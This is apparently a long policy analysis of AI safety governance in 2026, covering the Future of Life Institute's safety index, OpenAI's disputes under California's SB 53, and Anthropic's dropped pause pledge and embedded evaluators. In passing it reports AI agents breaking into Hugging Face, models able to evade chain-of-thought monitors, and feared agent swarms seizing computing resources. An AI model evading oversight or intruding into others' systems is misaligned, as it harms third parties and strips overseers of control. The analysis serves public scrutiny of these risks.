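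Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, and its openness may have lowered its score, but that doesn't explain why it came last. One indicator is whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is much easier when the model stays on the developer's servers. In 2024 the reviewers also criticised Meta for releasing its models' weights. But an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other company. Mistral had published neither, though it had promised the framework in Seoul in 2024. Z.ai also releases open-weight models, and its score was more than twice as high as Mistral's.

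In its survey response, Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing fast and solutions remained uncertain. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check whether the plan exists. The reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety.

### Who does the grading

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral party. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Axios pointed out that the institute's panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share its concern about advanced AI.

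The institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator records whether companies endorsed a statement the institute had promoted, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Another covers their positions on AI safety laws. A company that thinks a proposed law is badly written could lose marks for opposing it, even if its own testing is excellent. The superintelligence indicator probably had little effect in 2026. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader in the index who had signed the statement, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing.

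The panel also includes people involved in disputes with the companies. Sneha Revanur, who has served on it for all four editions, is president of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in August 2025. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but Revanur has at least an apparent conflict because she may be grading a company that subpoenaed her organisation.

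Her influence on the result would have been limited in any case. If one of seven reviewers marked a company down by a full letter in every domain, its overall score would fall by 0.14 points. That is more than enough to turn a C+ into a C, but far less than OpenAI's 0.96-point lead over Meta in 2026. OpenAI's governance grade rose from C- to C+ in the first edition after the subpoenas, so there is no sign that the panel punished it for them.

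The companies' ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their letter grades. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given Anthropic a B or an A, but it would still have found that Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy and Google did not. The institute publishes its evidence with links to the sources, so a company that thinks the panel was biased can point to any factual errors.

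### Disclosure or practice?

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who served on the first panel, said in a statement released by the Future of Life Institute that evaluations like the index can encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. Bad publicity is one way they could do this. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for "some of the worst grades possible". Meta answered the next survey, but DeepSeek and xAI did not.

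Meta may have answered the survey out of concern for its reputation, but its leadership had also changed. Alexandr Wang, who now runs its AI work, had warned before he joined that superintelligence could help rogue actors make biological weapons. The institute's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after he and others took over. Meta may have come to agree with its critics partly by hiring someone who already shared their view. But answering a survey takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of how far the change went.

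The institute's requests are a better test. In July 2025 it asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies in full, as OpenAI had. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so. Anthropic had told the institute by December 2025 that a public version was coming, so the index may have helped. But SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, took effect during that year and gave all four companies a separate reason to review their policies.

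Practices that take more time and money have declined instead. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only trial with human participants that measured whether a model made it easier to cause biological harm. Such trials require researchers to recruit people and compare how they do with and without the model. By December Anthropic's latest round of tests no longer included one, and when the institute assessed flagship models in 2026, it found that no company had run one on them.

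Anthropic dropped a second practice that the institute had praised. In July 2025 it did not train its models on users' conversations, but by December it was doing so by default. Commercial incentive is the obvious explanation, since user data helps improve products.

Neither change hurt Anthropic's standing. It ranked first in all three editions, with overall scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, so it had little reason to fear the next edition. Its risk assessment grade even rose to a B in the edition that noted the missing trial. With more than thirty indicators and no fixed weights, a company can easily make up for dropping a demanding practice with easier improvements elsewhere.

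A high rank may help a company sell its models. One reviewer in 2026 warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. By then, the four best-ranked companies had all weakened their pledges to pause development, and three still got at least a C overall.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that growing participation showed that companies cared. The article gives no example of a decision that the index changed. Participation had also stopped growing, with five of eight companies answering in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026.

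An internal memo showing that a company ran another test or delayed a release because of its grade would be much better evidence. So would a company fixing a fault that the institute had criticised but could not have checked. The institute can do little when a company stops caring about its grade. When xAI withdrew, the institute could lower its grade but could not make it answer the survey. Perhaps nobody at xAI found the time, or its lawyers didn't want written answers about safety in circulation while its parent company was preparing to sell shares.

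## OpenAI and California's AI safety law

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California can penalise AI companies for breaking their commitments, whereas the Future of Life Institute can only lower their grades. The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in summer 2025, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law in February 2026 and again in September. OpenAI denied both accusations and, between them, asked California to make the law stricter.

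### What the law requires

SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes most of their duties. A company must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- describe how it protects its models from theft and tampering;
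- tell the state within 15 days if unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control of one, leads to injury or damage;
- do so within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company must follow its framework and may not mislead anyone about whether it complies. A catastrophic risk is an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune report.

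SB 53 largely lets the company decide what its framework contains. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a developer only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when needed. He thought this made OpenAI's alleged breach "especially embarrassing".

Legislators had earlier passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), and made them liable for catastrophic harm their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, he objected that the bill set strict standards for large models whether or not anyone used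 them in high-risk settings. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53.

The new bill had no liability rule. It first required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote in September 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* warned that catching violations would now depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. That was a little too pessimistic, because the Midas Project found both of its alleged breaches by comparing public documents. But that method works only for promises that can be checked against public evidence. A watchdog can't use it to check whether OpenAI monitors its models internally in the way it describes, which an auditor could do.

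### The campaign against the bill

Opponents of SB 1047, including the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, had focused on its liability rules. Transformer reported that once those rules were gone, industry lobbyists instead told Wiener's office, mostly in private, that SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025. Liberal.gr reports that the letter did not name SB 53, but asked California to treat companies as complying with its safety rules if they met federal or European standards. OpenAI also warned about the burden on small companies, writing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". That argument applies poorly to the final law, because the heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. But legislators added that distinction late, so OpenAI may have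 had an earlier version in mind.

Quiroz-Gutierrez says that OpenAI lobbied against California's AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had denied opposing it. The letter is compatible with his denial if "oppose" means asking for a veto, but OpenAI's request would have weakened the law considerably. OpenAI had already committed to signing the European code, so meeting European requirements might have been enough to satisfy California's, leaving the state's attorney general with little to enforce.

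Anthropic endorsed SB 53, even though it would face the same duties as OpenAI. The cost of compliance alone therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted a way around the state's rules.

Transformer cites reports that the venture capitalist Ron Conway and other tech billionaires were also helping to fund Newsom's redistricting campaign. Jim Steyer, founder of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, expected Newsom's decision on SB 53 to depend on his need for the industry's money. But the redistricting money was not for fighting AI laws, and Newsom signed the bill.

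### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework. According to Nolan, the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

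OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

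If the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on the wording and on the model:

| Reading of the framework | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk is enough (Midas Project) | Breach | Breach |
| High cyber risk and autonomy are both needed (OpenAI) | No breach | Breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right about both the wording and the model. For example, if the two questions were independent and it had a 60% chance of being right about the wording and 80% about the model, its overall chance would be 48%.

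The evidence about the model is weaker than OpenAI's confident tone suggests. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that the company's experts agreed. But OpenAI has also said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt that proxy tests could show whether the new model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards. It doesn't prove that the model did, since the best model on a benchmark can still fall short of a fixed standard.

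Nathan Calvin of Encode rejected OpenAI's explanation about the wording. After reading the documents, he wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and he complained that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

Calvin's complaint about timing is the stronger one. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition before releasing the model. Anyone who relied on the framework would then have known the rule in advance. OpenAI deserves some credit for stating its reading in the system card, before the Midas Project complained.

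Liability exposure fits OpenAI's reply better than a lack of technical capability does. A lack of capability explains why OpenAI couldn't be sure about the model's autonomy, but not why it released the model without the safeguards despite that uncertainty. By calling the text ambiguous, OpenAI admitted to poor drafting but not to a breach, and SB 53 punishes only the breach.

### A second framework

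In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary that the European code requires. OpenAI says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI sets out three risk tiers for each of them except manipulation, where it says its approach is still exploratory. The tiers for loss of control combine how well a model works on its own with how well it can hide what it is doing:

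| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

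OpenAI promises to adapt its measures to the model "as appropriate" and to withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. The February dispute arose because a specific risk level seemed to trigger specific safeguards. A critic would find it much harder to prove a breach of the new text.

That could be a deliberate response to what happened in February, with OpenAI keeping its more precise promises in a document it doesn't designate under the law. It could also be ordinary compliance work, since a company that must satisfy California and the European Union has good reason to write one general document for both. Drafts from before February would help show which explanation is right. Either way, the Preparedness Framework may still matter legally, because OpenAI could be misleading people if it said it followed the framework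 and did not.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project complained again in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the group alleged OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. Capital's account lists three releases without published tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards had sections matching the new framework's four categories.

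OpenAI again denied breaking the law and said it published its results in its system cards and frameworks. The complaint was about the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI pointed to the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models instead and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. In February, it had answered a complaint about the Preparedness Framework by pointing to a system card.

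The omission matters little for cyber risk, because "Critical" means that a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously, which is very close to OpenAI's description of Tier 3. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so readers can't work out the loss-of-control tier from a Preparedness Framework rating.

Astra's loss-of-control tier is also hard to guess. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that models of this class "could evade our CoT monitors", the systems that read a model's chain of thought, "under adversarial conditions". Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, which resembles Tier 1. But if the model can do so reliably, it has one of the abilities that define Tier 2. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions,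 which is reassuring but doesn't determine its tier.

The Midas Project has a weaker case when it says that OpenAI promised to publish the tiers. In the framework, OpenAI says that it will estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model, and it can't have omitted one for manipulation, because it hasn't defined any. A court could still decide that "details" must include the main result, as most people would expect.

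OpenAI also says it reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, it has a loss-of-control assessment on file and could publish the result in a sentence. If it did not, it skipped part of the process it had promised to follow, which is more serious than leaving a line out of a system card. California could find out by asking for the internal report where OpenAI records these assessments.

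### What a breach would cost

California does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case against OpenAI over either complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Jenner & Block reported in November 2025 that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

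The fine alone would be a small expense for OpenAI. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. For a company that makes $20 billion, which is probably too low a figure for OpenAI in 2026, it is about 26 minutes of revenue. If a court counted each of the four disputed releases as one violation and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $4 million.

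Compliance can easily cost more than the fine. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" when it strengthened security for training and testing its models in the summer of 2026. A company that considered only the fine would pay it rather than delay its releases.

A formal finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework could cost it much more in other lawsuits than in fines. Transformer noted in 2025 that the policies published under SB 53 could strengthen future liability claims. If a finding raised OpenAI's chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit from 20% to 22%, its expected loss would rise by $40 million, ten times the fines in the example above.

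California's unfair competition law provides one route. It covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices", as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains, so a plaintiff could try to use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. The state's November 2026 suit relies on this law and on public nuisance. In it, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but the suit's caption doesn't cite SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated every misled customer as a separate violation, 400,000 customers would bring the total to $1 billion.

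Private groups can seek a court order under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, names OpenAI and four other developers as defendants. An order that delayed one major model could easily cost OpenAI more than $4 million.

A finding against OpenAI would probably help plaintiffs less in cases about individual users. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions suits by eight states over self-harm and more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in British Columbia. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, so a missing risk tier has little to do with how ChatGPT responded to a distressed teenager. The plaintiffs' lawyers might still use a breach to argue that jurors shouldn't trust OpenAI's other statements about safety.

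The threat of other lawsuits gives OpenAI a reason to obey SB 53, but also a reason never to admit a violation. It could probably have ended much of the September dispute by publishing three or four numbers. But doing so after the complaint might have looked like an admission of fault, and opposing lawyers could have used a high tier for loss of control against the company after the summer's incidents. It's also possible that nobody at OpenAI had matched the two frameworks in time for the system cards. If later cards include tiers without comment, that would suggest the company accepted the criticism but didn't want to say so.

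### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, about a month after OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, its global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to request changes to the law, and cites Politico's report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

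OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could both get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

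The definition has a large gap. Because an incident must both break through a third party's security and endanger confidential information, a model that did only the first would not count. Neither would a model that took over its own developer's systems, because the developer is not a third party. OpenAI's proposed cybersecurity rules would help prevent such a takeover, but developers would still not have to watch for one.

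The proposal went further than OpenAI's position earlier that summer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law published on 2 June, called for developers to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". It supported yearly independent audits and opposed blanket protection from liability. It also called for Congress to build on state laws like SB 53 and then override them on frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the plan appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

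### Agreement, reputation or rivals?

The change between June and August is the best evidence that OpenAI had come to agree with its critics. The July break-in had shown that a model can do damage before its release, and OpenAI then changed its proposal on that point. It had already moved partly toward its critics' position in June, when it proposed that outside assessors examine internal deployments and how companies monitor them. Reuters reports that on 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing such incidents, without waiting for legislators.

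The case for agreement also has weaknesses. Neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions audits among OpenAI's August requests. Audits were an obvious thing to request, since legislators had removed them from SB 53 the year before and OpenAI had endorsed them in June. The state has since accused the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI is more willing to support disclosure in general than to disclose information to the official requesting it.

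A wish to repair its reputation would explain OpenAI's timing well. The company had just suffered one of the worst episodes in its history, and asking for regulation let it appear as part of the solution. The request also committed it to very little. OpenAI published it ten days before 31 August, the deadline for California's legislature to pass most bills in even-numbered years, so legislators were unlikely to act on the proposal before the following year. However, OpenAI may simply have needed a month to work out what had gone wrong.

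Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, suggested a third motive to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Monitoring requires staff, software and computing power, and he argued it could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that young companies can't absorb such costs. Kimura did not think this motive ruled out a real need for the rules.

His argument works only if the new duties apply to small companies. If California kept the $500 million line, most start-ups would be exempt, and the burden would fall on Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which can afford monitoring but would rather not lose time to it. Suppose monitoring delays each new model by two weeks and OpenAI has to do it anyway after July. Without a law, a rival could skip the monitoring and launch two weeks earlier. A law would remove that advantage without delaying OpenAI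 any further.

A self-interested company and one that sincerely believed in monitoring would both want a stricter law, because both would fear falling behind rivals that took more risks. OpenAI's support for such a law therefore can't show whether it is motivated by self-interest or conviction, but the details of what it asks for could.

| What to look for | Agreement | Repair of reputation | Burden on rivals |
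|---|---|---|---|
| Draft text | A full amendment with deadlines, audits and penalties | Little beyond the August post | Detailed rules that match tools OpenAI already has |
| Incidents covered | All serious ones, including attacks on the developer's own systems | Mainly the kind already in the news | Those that are costliest for others to monitor |
| Companies covered | Those with dangerous models, with help for small ones | No firm position | A lower revenue line and no help for small companies |
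| Lobbying | Continues when the bill becomes costly for OpenAI | Fades with the news coverage | Resists exemptions for competitors |

California's lobbying disclosures would answer only part of this question. Companies that employ lobbyists must report which bills they tried to influence and how much they spent, but not which side they took. Letters to legislative committees and the edits that OpenAI's lobbyists suggested would be more useful. If OpenAI supported the amendment in public while asking Wiener's office to narrow the definition of an incident further, agreement would look much less likely.

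OpenAI's lobbying in Washington could be even more revealing, because the company still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI would be defending its August proposal where it matters most if it insisted that the federal law also cover models in training. Accepting a federal law that covers only released models would help remove the rule it asked California to write.

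## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and its offer to embed outside evaluators

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised on its own to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This was harder than asking California for stricter monitoring rules, as OpenAI did, because a law would bind rivals too. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Seven months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down and offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

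Anthropic markets itself partly as a cautious developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted AI companies to compete on safety. That reputation gives Anthropic more to lose than xAI by dropping a safety promise, so its case is a good test of whether reputation can hold a developer to an expensive commitment.

### From a pause to a conditional delay

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), came out in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels and listed the controls required at each. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 but said it was maintaining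 "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

That last phrase comes from the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

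An appendix keeps some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The old policy called for a pause in all three of these situations if safeguards were not ready:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
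| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong safety case, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Rivals have or will soon have such models, and all of them can make a strong safety case | To delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk as much as theirs do |
| Rivals have or will soon have such models, and at least one cannot make a strong safety case | No promise to delay |

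The situation in the bottom row seems the most likely of the three, because the leading developers are close together and treat safety so differently. One careless company at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to wait. Uncertainty can also release it, because the other two promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

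### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research or influence the field.

Whether a pause would backfire in this way depends on how rivals react. Suppose four companies build frontier models. A careful one adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe and the other three add 1 point each, for a total of 3.5. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3. But if its customers and researchers move to the other three, and each of those then adds 1.2 points, the total rises to 3.6. In this invented example, the pause raises the total if each rival's contribution grows by more than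 about 0.17 points. Anthropic argues that a pause could make the world less safe, but it does not estimate how much risk its own pause would remove or how much its rivals would add.

Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A critic could say it gave up the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice. But dropping the pledge was more honest than leaving it in print and breaking it under pressure. Anthropic at least changed its written commitment in advance, unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex.

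Anthropic's second reason is the limits of evaluation science. It writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

By July, Anthropic had replaced its February definition of a highly capable model with a longer one. A model now qualifies if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a likely cause. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether either condition is met.

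But uncertain tests don't explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise. When it revised its policy in October 2024, it had already abandoned predefined tests because they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, yet it kept the pause commitment. If measurement were the main obstacle, Anthropic could have made its remaining promises depend on the state of the tests, but it made them depend on competitors instead.

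Anthropic was fairly open about why it dropped its pause pledge. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

### Was the pledge ever binding?

The same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone at Anthropic who was not writing on its behalf, defended the change as one that Anthropic had allowed for from the start. The post pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

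The best criticism came from a reader on the forum LessWrong, who wrote in reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had been asking about a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which he thought Anthropic had broken. He says staff told him almost every time that the policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

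He is one person recalling private conversations, but the post partly concedes his point. It says that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause unilaterally and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

An escape clause protects Anthropic against the charge that it broke the letter of its policy, but it doesn't help much with people who acted on the impression that the company would pause. Amodei has since written that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who took a job there because of the pause pledge, or stopped criticising the company because of it, gave Anthropic something valuable that they can't easily take back.

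The damage may also extend to other companies' promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. He reported that some outsiders had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because a company can still keep promises that require little sacrifice, and Anthropic has kept some of those.

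### Later versions and other developers

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July without restoring the pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the sentence about not committing unilaterally and the explanation about collective action, but changes some of the thresholds. In February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. By July, a model had to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. That requirement is harder to meet, but Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm that counts, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it.

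In the same month, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached certain red lines. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Four competitors have loosened the same kind of promise. Competition explains this better than a change of heart at one of them, because each company's pledge becomes harder to keep as the others abandon theirs. But the four also share the same immature tests, so technical limits could also explain the pattern.

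In November, Amodei gave the clearest answer to those who wanted the pledge restored. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That assurance depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the old policy had tied a pause to missing safeguards, which outsiders could at least argue about.

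### The offer of September 2026

By September Amodei was nonetheless arguing that developers had to slow down. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

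His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The other two steps depend on rivals or governments acting. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

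Anthropic is offering to embed outside evaluators, which delays nothing, and asking for a joint agreement on the rest. A company that expects to be overtaken if it slows down alone would make this offer, but so would one that sincerely believes a lone pause would backfire. Amodei's practical case for starting with evaluators is also sound, because companies are unlikely to honour a shared limit on the pace of development if nobody can check who is complying.

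On the same day, 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with "employee-like access" a good idea. Elon Musk backed the call to pace frontier AI development but thought research itself was unlikely to slow.

Others distrusted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had narrowly made a profit two quarters in a row and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. An industry-wide slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, and a reputation for caution could help sell its shares. These interests are a good reason to treat Amodei's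 account of his motives as evidence from an interested party. They are a weaker objection to embedding outside evaluators, who would be as useful to the public whatever he hoped to gain.

### What Anthropic delivered

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a reprint of a Reuters report, gives the main terms. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can object to them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

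The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR has separated the six evaluators from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

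Excluding architecture could matter a great deal, because the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator who can't see the design may have to infer that problem from the model's behaviour or ask the company for permission to examine the design.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three access tiers the company is setting up. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage, and Anthropic was still talking to Hugging Face and others.

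METR's terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Press attention and METR's bargaining may therefore partly explain the improvement.

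### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI was slower and gave less. Financial Express reported that it was still finalising contracts on 9 October. It announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI had been working on the agreements for at least five weeks by then, so the lawsuit can't have prompted them, though it may have made the company more eager to announce them.

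The terms vary, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026):

| Assessor | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" | Narrower than METR's own October proposal for assessing alignment |
| Apollo Research | Four months of work within OpenAI | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to, and can withhold information over security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
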